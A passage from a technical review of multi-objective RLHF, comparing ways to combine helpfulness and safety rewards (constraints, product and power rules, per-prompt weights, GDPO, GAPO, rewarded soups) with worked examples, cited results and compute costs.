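Minimum scores have a theoretical advantage over weights because they can select any undominated point, including one where the frontier curves inward. If each minimum $b_k$ is set to that point's score on objective $k$, no policy that meets the minimums can have a higher $J_1$, because it would dominate the point.

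The minimums are hard to choose. If they are too low they have no effect, and if they are too high no policy can meet them. Agnihotri tested MOPO on the helpful-assistant and summarisation tasks that many MORLHF papers use, and reports that it scales to models with billions of parameters and is robust to its settings. He also warns that methods with a learned multiplier often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate. Oscillation is expected in a dent in the Pareto front, because no multiplier makes the desired policy the best one there.

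### Combining the scores of each response differently

A limit on average scores can't distinguish a model that always gives moderate responses from one that mixes extremes with the same average, but a non-linear reward for each response can. The *Llama 2* rule described earlier is non-linear because it switches from the helpfulness score to the safety score for risky prompts and for safety scores below 0.15. No pair of fixed weights reproduces that switch, although Dai and colleagues describe *Llama 2*'s approach as a manual weighting of rewards.

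OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe and which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores:

$$r = h\cdot s, \qquad h,s\in[0,1]$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a fully compliant response and 0 for a severe violation. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the response does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying interests in another way, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

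A third family of rules runs from the weighted sum to the worst score. *Projection Optimization* uses

$$r=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p\le 1$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are objective weights and the rewards must not be negative. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values favour balance. At equal weights, a response with scores of 1 and 1 gets a reward of 1 whatever $p$ is, while a response with scores of 2 and 0 gets 1 at $p=1$ and only 0.5 at $p=0.5$. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the reward becomes the lowest score.

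To compare the rules, we can score the three answers from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and safety. The refusal gets (0.1, 1), the middling answer (0.4, 0.4) and the unguarded one (1, 0).

| Rule | Refusal | Middling answer | Unguarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weights sum | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| *Llama 2* switch, prompt tagged as risky | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| *Llama 2* switch, prompt not tagged | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
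| Product | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Power rule with p = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The switch works best when the tags are accurate and some harms are unacceptable however helpful the response is. On a tagged prompt, though, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so a bare refusal scores as well as a thoughtful one. The reward can also fall when a response's safety score rises past the threshold. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

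Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives no reward to a severe violation and little to a bare refusal, but it still lets helpfulness make up for some lack of safety. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4. Giving credit for indirect help reduces the risk that the less safe response scores higher, because a good refusal can then have a high helpfulness score.

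In a controlled experiment, the OpenAI researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On prompts with malicious intent, the safe-completion model's safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, and the two models were similarly safe. On ambiguous prompts, the safe-completion model was also safer. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's content policy, rated 90% of its responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

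GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

These results are good evidence for safe completions over refusal training. They provide little evidence on whether multiplying the two scores works better than a weighted sum, because OpenAI didn't test one on the same scores. The new training also changed the example answers, the content policy for illicit behaviour and the meaning of helpfulness. A weighted sum might have kept much of the benefit if it had also counted an informative refusal as helpful.

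*Projection Optimization* offers a comparison with weighted sums. Its method starts from a target, namely all pairs of average scores for which the power rule gives at least some value $c$. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights, starting with equal ones.
2. Measure that policy's average scores, less the KL penalty.
3. Find the nearest point in the target.
4. Use the direction towards that point to set the next weights.

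In the paper, Xiong and Singh tested a practical seven-round version on Llama 2 7B, with $p = 0.5$. The table shows the remaining distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness, so lower is better. "Mixed decoding" combines the next-word probabilities of single-reward models.

| Weights α | PPO on the power rule | Mixed decoding | Rewarded soups | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
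| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.229 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.459 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.314 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.004 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.067 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.526 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 0.184 |

The iterative method came closest in every row. For harmlessness and humour its lead over mixed decoding was much smaller, and at weights of 0.3 and 0.7 mixed decoding was slightly closer, at a distance of 0.572 against 0.578. The iterative method also minimises this distance, whereas the linear methods optimise for a high weighted sum.

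Training directly on the power rule worked poorly. Negative rewards had to be set to zero, which the paper suggests left the policy with nothing to learn from. A non-linear rule may therefore be a bad training signal even if it describes what people want.

The iterative method applies the rule to average scores, so it does not prevent lotteries. Its theoretical version even returns a random mixture of the policies from all its rounds.

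In another experiment, the rule for combining scores hardly mattered. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for twelve principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and combined their scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median, the geometric mean and an average with a penalty for disagreement. In evaluations by GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-2-medium did much better when trained with any of the seven than with a single preference model, but the differences between the seven were indistinguishable from noise.

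This may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of Williams's principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when scores agree, most sensible rules for combining them pick the same response. Lee and colleagues found that their reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked two responses in the same order only 26% of the time, so the choice of rule matters much more there.

### Different weights for different prompts

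A fixed weighting applies the same exchange rate to a question about soup and a question about explosives. *Preference Orchestrator* replaces it with a small network that reads the prompt and outputs the objective weights. To train the network, the method scores the response that annotators preferred with every reward model and turns the scores into target weights:

$$w_k^*=\frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

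The temperature τ controls how much the largest score dominates. At τ = 1, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. MORLHF then proceeds as usual, except that the weights vary from prompt to prompt.

The paper tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with reward models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The first two columns give win rates against versions of GPT-4, with GPT-4o as the judge.

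| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| PPO with a single reward | 39.5% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| MORLHF, equal weights | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| MORLHF, weights chosen per prompt | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

Weights chosen per prompt beat equal weights on all three benchmarks. But on two of them, MORLHF with equal weights did worse than the model did before any preference training, which suggests that this run went badly. Some of the gain from per-prompt weights may come from avoiding that problem. The comparison also used only one fixed weighting and no harmlessness objective.

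The paper's theorem puts a lower bound on each method's shortfall, and the bound for weights chosen per prompt shrinks to zero as training data grows. The shortfall can still be large when its lower bound is zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't prove that these weights are better.

The target weights are also flawed, because a high score on the preferred response doesn't mean that the objective decided the annotator's choice. For example, two answers to a question about soup are probably both harmless, so the preferred one will have a high harmlessness score, and the formula will give harmlessness a large weight even though it didn't affect the choice. The gap between the two responses' scores on each objective would be a better guide.

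If optimization is perfect and the policy is judged by its average scores, varying the weights across prompts can only make the policy worse. Suppose the helpfulness weight is 0.75 for questions about soup and 0.25 for questions about chemistry. Training would then favor a change to the soup answer that gained one point of helpfulness and lost two of harmlessness, but not a change to the chemistry answer that gained one point of helpfulness and lost only half a point of harmlessness. Making the second change instead of the first would give the same average helpfulness with less harm, so the policy with varying weights is dominated.

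A policy trained with weights chosen per prompt might be better than one trained with a fixed weighted sum. A half-point difference in harmlessness score could reflect a serious danger on a chemistry question, while a two-point difference on a question about soup could reflect a slightly careless tone. Choosing weights per prompt makes sense as a correction for this, since Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts.

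Learned weights reproduce flaws in the choices they are fitted to. When Williams fitted one set of weights to human preferences, the weight on avoiding sycophancy was negative because people had tended to prefer the more flattering responses. He points out that a developer can see and change such a weight, which is harder when a single reward model has learned to favor flattery.

### The defence of weighted sums

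Several of these alternatives turn out to be weighted sums whose weights the developer didn't choose. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the Safe RLHF objective as the average of

$$r-\lambda\,(c-d)$$

where $d$ is now the maximum average cost. Once λ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best, so what remains is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness.

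Such a λ exists for the constrained optimum if developers can mix policies freely and at least one policy falls strictly within the limit. The attainable combinations of penalised helpfulness and harmlessness then form a convex set if we also include every worse combination, and a straight line touches this set at the constrained optimum. The line's slope is the multiplier λ.

In the earlier example with the guarded answer, suppose a developer sets β to 2.5 and maximises helpfulness subject to an average harmlessness of 0.65. The multiplier on the harmlessness constraint is about 1.5. The objective is then helpfulness plus 1.5 times harmlessness minus 2.5 times the KL divergence, which is 2.5 times the MORLHF objective with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and β at 1. Both objectives give the same policy, with 28% refusals, 51% guarded answers and 21% unguarded ones. A MORLHF grid would contain this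 policy only if it included β at 1 as well as these weights.

Maximising the worst objective also reduces to a weighted sum. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, rewrite it in two steps. The lowest of several average rewards equals the lowest weighted sum over all possible weightings, because putting all the weight on the worst objective gives the smallest total. A minimax theorem then allows the order of the two optimisations to change:

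$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mathbf{w}}\,\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)\big]=\min_{\mathbf{w}}\,\max_\pi\,\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)\big]$$

The right side is ordinary MORLHF at the least favourable weighting. In the guarded-answer example with β = 1, that weighting is about 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, and both objectives average 0.65. Wang and colleagues first normalise the rewards, because otherwise an objective whose scores are always the lowest would receive all the weight.

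The practical method in *Projection Optimization* also ends with one set of weights and the policy that suits them, so its advantage over the other linear methods is that it searches for good weights.

A fixed weighted sum can also represent rules that score each response separately, if developers may change the rewards before adding them. Replacing the harmlessness score with a very large penalty for any response above a cost limit imitates the original limit in Safe RLHF. Developers can also use the product of helpfulness and safety as a single reward. But they must then make the hard decisions when they design the scores rather than when they choose the weights. Williams notes that a fixed weighted sum is in theory no more expressive than a single reward function, and that its practical benefit is making that function easier to specify.

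A developer who knows how much average harm is acceptable can set that limit directly in the constrained formulation, but would have to find the matching weight by trial and error. If the next batch of training prompts is more dangerous, a fixed weight keeps the same trade-off between helpfulness and harm and lets average harm rise, while a learned multiplier increases until harm is back at the limit. If retraining the reward models shifts their scales, the developer has to recheck both the weight and the limit, unless the cost model has a fixed zero like the one in Safe RLHF.

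## Why several rewards can make training less stable

The oracle argument's last premise is that each run reaches the highest weighted sum for its objective weights. Researchers in multi-objective alignment often doubt this because they consider training on several rewards less stable than training on one. PPO and GRPO receive one number per response in either case, so the number of reward models alone can't cause instability. If several rewards do make training less stable, the cause must be how they combine. They may pull the policy in opposite directions, have very different scales, or mix pass-or-fail checks with continuous ratings.

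### What researchers assert and what they measure

Researchers can measure stability by repeating a run with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and seeing how widely the results spread. They can also check how smoothly the training curves rise, or count the runs that collapse, meaning that performance falls sharply and doesn't recover.

Zhou and colleagues state that conflicting objectives worsen RLHF's instability, but the only training curves in their paper compare ordinary DPO with their own multi-objective version of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about weighted rewards in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, but report no repeated seeds or training curves.

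Training on one reward isn't always stable either. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) reports that crediting individual sentences for the reward cut fluctuations in the training objective to about a tenth of their level in ordinary RLHF. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward, apparently for correctness alone. With one type of adapter (a small set of added parameters), one of three seeds ended at 0.8% on the test, while all three were stable with LoRA, a more common type. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) also reports seed-dependent collapses in agents trained with GRPO. A collapse in a MORLHF run is therefore weak evidence that the extra reward was the cause.

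Better evidence would come from training the same model with the same algorithm on one reward and on several, with many seeds for each, and comparing the spread of results. None of the studies discussed here does this. The closest is the mathematics experiment by Li, Woo and colleagues described earlier, but its added length reward led the policy to settle on short guesses, which is a different failure from variation between seeds.

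Some indirect evidence suggests that MORLHF runs can be fairly orderly. Karouzos and Aletras used GRPO to train a separate model at each of five weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, for each of four base models. If training were very erratic, raising an objective's weight would often lower its score. This happened in only 4 of the 32 comparisons between neighbouring weightings, whereas chance would give about 16. The runs trained small adapters for 500 updates, so larger or longer runs may be less orderly.

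### Conflicting gradients

Each update moves the model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that raises the training objective fastest. Because MORLHF trains on a weighted sum of rewards, its reward gradient is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.8, 0.6) for harmlessness. Both have length 1, but they are 143° apart. At equal weights, the combined gradient is

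$$\tfrac12\,(1,\,0)+\tfrac12\,(-0.8,\,0.6)=(0.1,\,0.3)$$

which has a length of only 0.32. A small step along it still improves both objectives, but each improves only a tenth as much as it would from the same learning rate applied to its own gradient.

Noise makes this worse, because training estimates the gradients from a batch of sampled responses and the estimates always contain some random error. If the errors in the two gradients are independent and equally large, averaging shrinks the error to 0.71 of its former size but shrinks the gradient itself to 0.32. Restoring the original ratio of gradient to error would take five times as many responses per update.

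The rewards can cancel in the same way. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.6, close to what Fu and colleagues measured across prompts. The variance of their average is then

$$\tfrac14\,(1+1-2\times 0.6)=0.2$$

If independent noise makes up 10% of the variance of each score, it makes up 25% of the variance of the average. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the noise along with everything else. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, calls the variance of the advantages a primary source of instability when a model learns from its own new responses.

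Gradients can conflict even when training is going well. At the best policy for a given weighting, the weighted gradients must cancel, because otherwise another step would raise the weighted total. Single-objective RLHF likewise ends where the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty cancel. Strong conflict late in a run may therefore just mean that training has nearly finished. Early conflict is more of a problem, because a small, noisy combined gradient can leave the policy well short of the maximum.

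### Unequal scales

The scale of a reward affects what its objective weight means, as explained earlier, and it also affects how much the policy can learn about each objective. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 3 and 0.3. With equal weights, the larger one supplies this share of the variance of their sum:

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+0.3^2}=\frac{9}{9.09}\approx 99\%$$

The summed reward has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the smaller reward. Scoring two standard deviations above average on the smaller reward raises the sum only as much as scoring a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the larger. The policy therefore learns about the smaller reward very slowly, and random variation in the larger one can easily hide differences in the smaller one.

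Weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 would balance the two rewards at the start of training, but the balance can shift. For example, once nearly every response to a prompt is harmless, the harmlessness scores differ little, so they have less influence on the update.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was either 0 or 1. The length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell at first. This happened because length was easier to learn, not because the rewards had different ranges.

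Changing the weights did little to correct this. On a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to competition problems ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

### Pass-or-fail rewards beside continuous ones

Zhou and colleagues suggest that mixing types of reward also adds noise. They trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions at length from supplied passages, using the dataset and error-based rewards of Wu and colleagues. Each run combined an overall preference score with a reward for either relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. The relevance and accuracy rewards gave +1 or −1 for each stretch of text, depending on whether a classifier found an error. The completeness and preference rewards gave a continuous score for the whole answer.

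MORLHF performed worse than MODPO, Zhou and colleagues' extension of DPO to several objectives, on all three pairs of rewards at similar KL divergences. MODPO's advantage was most consistent when the preference score was paired with relevance or accuracy. The researchers suggest that the jumps in these rewards made MORLHF's gradients noisier. In two further experiments with three rewards, MODPO's Pareto front dominated MORLHF's, by a large margin when the rewards were relevance, accuracy and preference.

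The explanation is plausible. Suppose an answer has ten stretches of text, each with an independent 80% chance of passing, and each scores +1 if it passes and −1 if it fails. The total then averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Two answers from an unchanged policy can therefore differ by several points by chance, which could hide a small but real difference in the preference score.

But MORLHF also trailed when both rewards were continuous, so mixing reward types can't be the whole cause. The researchers didn't measure gradient noise, and PPO itself may have been the weaker method on this task. Their grid of weights included training on the preference score alone, which could help test this, but they don't discuss that case separately. Mixing types doesn't prevent learning either, since Wu and colleagues had trained with the same mix, and changing the relevance weight shifted the results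 in the expected direction. A cleaner test would replace each +1 or −1 with the classifier's estimated probability of an error, which is continuous, and leave everything else unchanged.

### Standardising each reward first

GRPO standardises the combined reward within each group of responses, so different reward vectors can get the same advantage. GDPO instead standardises each reward before adding them. The table shows every case for two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights.

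| Totals for the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation and leave out the final batch step in GDPO.

GRPO can also exaggerate a near-tie. Suppose the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and each of two responses passes a different check. The weighted rewards differ by only 0.02, yet GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. With GDPO, they are −0.014 and 0.014.

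Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They also tried the simpler fix of not dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
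| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did better on both measures, while the simpler fix failed to teach the format at all. However, GDPO's runs varied more in how long they took to learn the format. Some runs also failed to converge without GDPO's final step, which standardises the advantages across the batch.

On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of 500 GRPO training steps and its longest answers grew longer, while both measures kept improving under GDPO. After training, the GDPO model scored 29.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and the GRPO model scored 23.1%. The original model had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 6.5% for GDPO and 10.8% for GRPO. GDPO's lead on AIME was smaller for two larger models (2.9 and 2.3 points),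 and GRPO scored slightly higher on a few other tests.

GDPO also did better than GRPO on code. With rewards for passing tests and for short answers, its pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher on four benchmarks. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

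These results favour GDPO over GRPO when there are several rewards. They don't show that the extra reward caused GRPO's decline in mathematics, because the researchers didn't compare against training on correctness alone. Other projects have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026), on rewriting prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), on search agents.

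In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras tested reward standardisation on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, LambdaMix, is a conditioned policy with one adapter per objective, which it blends according to the objective weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, hypervolume (higher is better) was 0.8735 when they standardised each reward and 0.8481 when they didn't. They also trained separate models for each weighting with GRPO and GDPO, which is a more direct test for MORLHF. The table shows how much standardisation changed hypervolume in each case.

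| Base model | LambdaMix | Per-weighting runs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.060 | −0.008 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.024 | −0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.025 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +0.028 | +0.002 |

Standardisation helped LambdaMix on all four models but made no consistent difference to the per-weighting runs. Without repeated seeds, the smaller changes could easily be chance. Part of LambdaMix's gain may also come from standardising within each group, which avoids comparing responses to different prompts. In the paper's diagram, the version without standardisation adds the raw rewards and normalises them only across the whole batch, so it may make such comparisons.

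LambdaMix's gains didn't carry over to every task. In mathematics with formatting instructions, standardisation raised hypervolume on two models and lowered it on the other two. On the task of rewriting comments to reveal less about their writers, it lowered hypervolume on both models tested. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising rewards that already share a range can unbalance them, by giving extra influence to a reward that barely varies within a group.

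Suppose two answers to a question about soup score 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and 5.00 and 5.01 for harmlessness. At equal weights, their weighted sums are 4.00 and about 3.01, so the first answer is clearly better. GDPO scales up the tiny gap in harmlessness until it is as large as the gap in helpfulness. The two gaps then cancel, so both answers get an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

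Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that the update then need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. GRPO still ranks the responses to each prompt by that sum, but GDPO may not. A GDPO run for a given weighting could therefore train without problems and still miss the highest raw weighted sum, which the oracle argument requires it to reach.

### Rescaling the gradients

Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), proposed by Li, Zhang and colleagues, rescales the gradients instead of the rewards. It builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Unless that average is zero, a small step along it improves every objective.

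For the two gradients in the earlier example, the shortest weighted average is the equally weighted one, (0.1, 0.3). Now suppose the helpfulness gradient is ten times as long, (10, 0). The equally weighted average becomes (4.6, 0.3), and a step along it makes harmlessness worse. MGDA avoids this by putting 92% of the weight on the harmlessness gradient, so that both objectives improve equally. But this slows progress on helpfulness, even though it has much more room to improve.

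GAPO divides each gradient by its length before looking for the shortest average. In the example, this gives (0.1, 0.3) again, and both objectives improve, helpfulness ten times as fast as harmlessness. A second version divides by the square of the length, which favours the objective with the longer gradient even more.

For users who want to choose the balance, a variant called P-GAPO skips the search and applies the objective weights $\lambda_i$ to the normalised gradients:

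$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i \lambda_i\, \frac{\nabla J_i(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla J_i(\theta)\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_i$ for objective $i$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Storing a full gradient for every objective would take too much memory, so the researchers used gradients from the last layer instead.

One experiment compared P-GAPO with MORLHF at four helpfulness weights, training Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with the Beaver scoring models. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and MORLHF did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. According to the researchers, MORLHF does better when one objective dominates because it optimises that objective directly, with little conflict to manage.

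GAPO, the version without user weights, averaged 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for plain MGDA and 5.02 and 1.83 for Safe RLHF. This comparison left out MORLHF, and the Beaver models that produced the scores were also used to train the policies. GPT-4o, an independent judge, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, but the researchers didn't use it to compare P-GAPO with MORLHF.

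Like GDPO, P-GAPO changes what the weights mean. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the combined gradient has a length of at least 0.2 if neither separate gradient is zero, because two vectors of lengths 0.4 and 0.6 can't fully cancel. With exact gradients, training would keep drifting towards the objective with the larger weight instead of settling on a compromise. Real gradients are noisy and the learning rate falls during the run, so training does stop, but where it stops depends partly on the learning rate schedule.

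P-GAPO's lead at the balanced weightings still suggests that MORLHF did not reach its best result there. If a P-GAPO model scores higher on both objectives than the MORLHF model with the same weights, then either the MORLHF run missed its maximum or the P-GAPO model moved further from the reference policy. The published comparison plots only the two scores, so it doesn't show which happened.

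## What one model per weighting costs, and the cheaper methods

Even if every MORLHF run went smoothly, a developer would need a separate run for each weighting they wanted to offer. A single run takes little more compute than ordinary RLHF, so how much this matters depends on the number of weightings.

### The price of one run

In 2024 Yang and colleagues published training times for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, measured in GPU hours (one graphics chip working for one hour). Five MORLHF runs took 1,477.1 GPU hours, or about 295 each. The two single-reward runs used for rewarded soups took 622.7, or about 311 each.

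Two of the five weightings, 0 and 1, are single-objective runs, so the other three runs account for the difference of 854.4 hours, or about 285 hours each. Two runs of that length would take up all but 53 of the 622.7 hours. Both methods start from a model trained with 20,000 supervised steps, and a stage of that length took 54 hours elsewhere in the same experiment. Each total therefore probably includes this stage once, with a PPO run taking about 285 hours whether it uses one reward or two.

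A second reward model adds little computation because it scores each finished response in a single pass. The policy has to generate the response token by token, the reference policy has to process it, and in this experiment PPO then made four training passes over it. The reward models were about a ninth of the policy's size, so by a rough count the second one added around 1% to the computation. A second reward model as large as the policy would add around 10%.

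If a developer already knows the right objective weights, MORLHF needs only one training run, while rewarded soups would need two to produce a single model for those weights.

### How the grid grows

The expense comes from repetition. With $n$ objectives and weights in steps of $1/k$, the number of weightings is the number of ways to divide $k$ equal shares among $n$ objectives:

$$\binom{k+n-1}{n-1}$$

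The table applies this to steps of 0.1, at 285 GPU hours per run. The last column is for methods that need only one run per objective.

| Objectives | Weightings | GPU hours, one run per weighting | GPU hours, one run per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3,100 | 570 |
| 3 | 66 | 18,800 | 850 |
| 4 | 286 | 81,500 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 285,000 | 1,400 |

The work in the bottom row would take one chip more than 32 years, so researchers have used coarser grids. With three objectives, Zhou and colleagues used steps of one third, which gives ten weightings, and Yang and colleagues trained MORLHF only at equal weights.

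Most of these experiments need little storage because they train only small adapters on top of a shared base model. A full copy of a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 18 gigabytes. Karouzos and Aletras stored 33.1 million adapter parameters for five separately trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, less than 0.4% of the size of the base model.

### What the published totals include

In October 2026 Lee and colleagues published a second set of totals, for the same base model trained on BeaverTails. The new set includes MAESTRO, their own conditioned policy. The table lists these totals beside the 2024 figures.

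| Method | HH-RLHF, 2024 | BeaverTails, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,477.1 (5 runs) | 101.94 (11 runs) |
| Rewarded soups | 622.7 (2 runs) | 18.53 (2 runs) |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153.2 | 20.12 |
| MAESTRO | – | 8.95 |

A MORLHF run took 9.27 hours in the second experiment, about a thirtieth of the time it took in the first. The second experiment used newer chips (A100s instead of V100s) and about 30,000 training examples instead of about 160,000, so hours from different papers are not comparable. The ratios between methods also change. Rewards-in-Context took about half as many hours as one PPO run in 2024 and more than twice as many in 2026.

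Two differences probably explain most of that reversal. PPO made one pass through the prompts, so a smaller dataset reduced its compute, while Rewards-in-Context kept the same fixed number of supervised steps. The 2026 totals for MORLHF and rewarded soups are also almost exactly proportional to the number of runs, so they appear to exclude any shared supervised stage. The total for Rewards-in-Context has to include supervised training because the method consists mostly of it.

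MAESTRO took 8.95 hours, which is 9% of the MORLHF total but about the same as a single MORLHF run. With a grid of five weightings, MORLHF would have taken about five times as many hours as MAESTRO, instead of eleven times as many. Neither set of totals includes training the reward models, since both teams used existing ones.

Zhou and colleagues instead report the GPU hours needed to train one language model. For safety alignment on a 10,000-example subset of BeaverTails, MORLHF took 13.8 hours and their method, MODPO, took 4.0. For long answers to questions, the figures were 34.0 and 9.4. They exclude the time to train the extra reward model that MODPO needs, because a developer trains it once and reuses it for every weighting. MODPO cuts the GPU hours per run by a factor of about three and a half, but its total still grows with the number of weightings because each one needs its own run.

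Karouzos and Aletras count generated responses instead of hours. Their method, LambdaMix, used 32,000 responses in one training run, while five separate runs, one per weighting, used 160,000 in total. This comparison doesn't depend on hardware, but it leaves out differences in how long each response takes to process.

### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded soups mixes single-reward models that were all trained from the same starting model. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters after training on reward $i$ alone, the model for objective weights $\mathbf{w}$ has the parameters

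$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Suppose a parameter ends at 0.60 in the helpfulness run and 0.46 in the harmlessness run. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the parameter is 0.558 in the mixed model. The mixed model runs as fast as either of the two trained models, and making another one for a new weighting takes no training.

The mixing coefficients don't have to equal the objective weights. Rame and colleagues describe trying several coefficients on validation prompts and keeping the mixture that scores highest on the user's own reward.

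Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two good models need not be good. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that a mixed model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of its component models' scores, and that the mixtures trace out the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards' curvatures are aligned.

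The simplest case shows why. Suppose each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its own best point, so that $r_i(\theta) = c_i - h\,\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\theta-\theta_i)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

which is exactly the mixed model. If one reward falls off faster than the other, but still equally in all directions, the best point stays on the line between the two parents and only the mixing coefficient changes. If the rates differ by direction, the best point can leave the line altogether. That is why averaging missed the optimum in the toy problem of Xie and colleagues.

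Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, in some cases no mixture of the parents' parameters gives the best policy. They also describe how parameter averaging can break a model. Attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Flipping the sign of both leaves their product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But an equal mixture of the original and the flipped copy has queries and keys of zero, so the layer gives every token equal weight.

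Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, so two runs from the same pretrained model are unlikely to end up far apart. Averaging their parameters depends on this shared start, and Rame and colleagues note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding also starts from one model per reward. It combines the models' predictions during generation and leaves their parameters unchanged.

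The method uses the link between ideal policies noted earlier. If each single-reward policy is the exact optimum for the same reference policy and the same β, then $\pi_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}/Z_i$ for each prompt. Raising each policy to the power of its objective weight and multiplying gives

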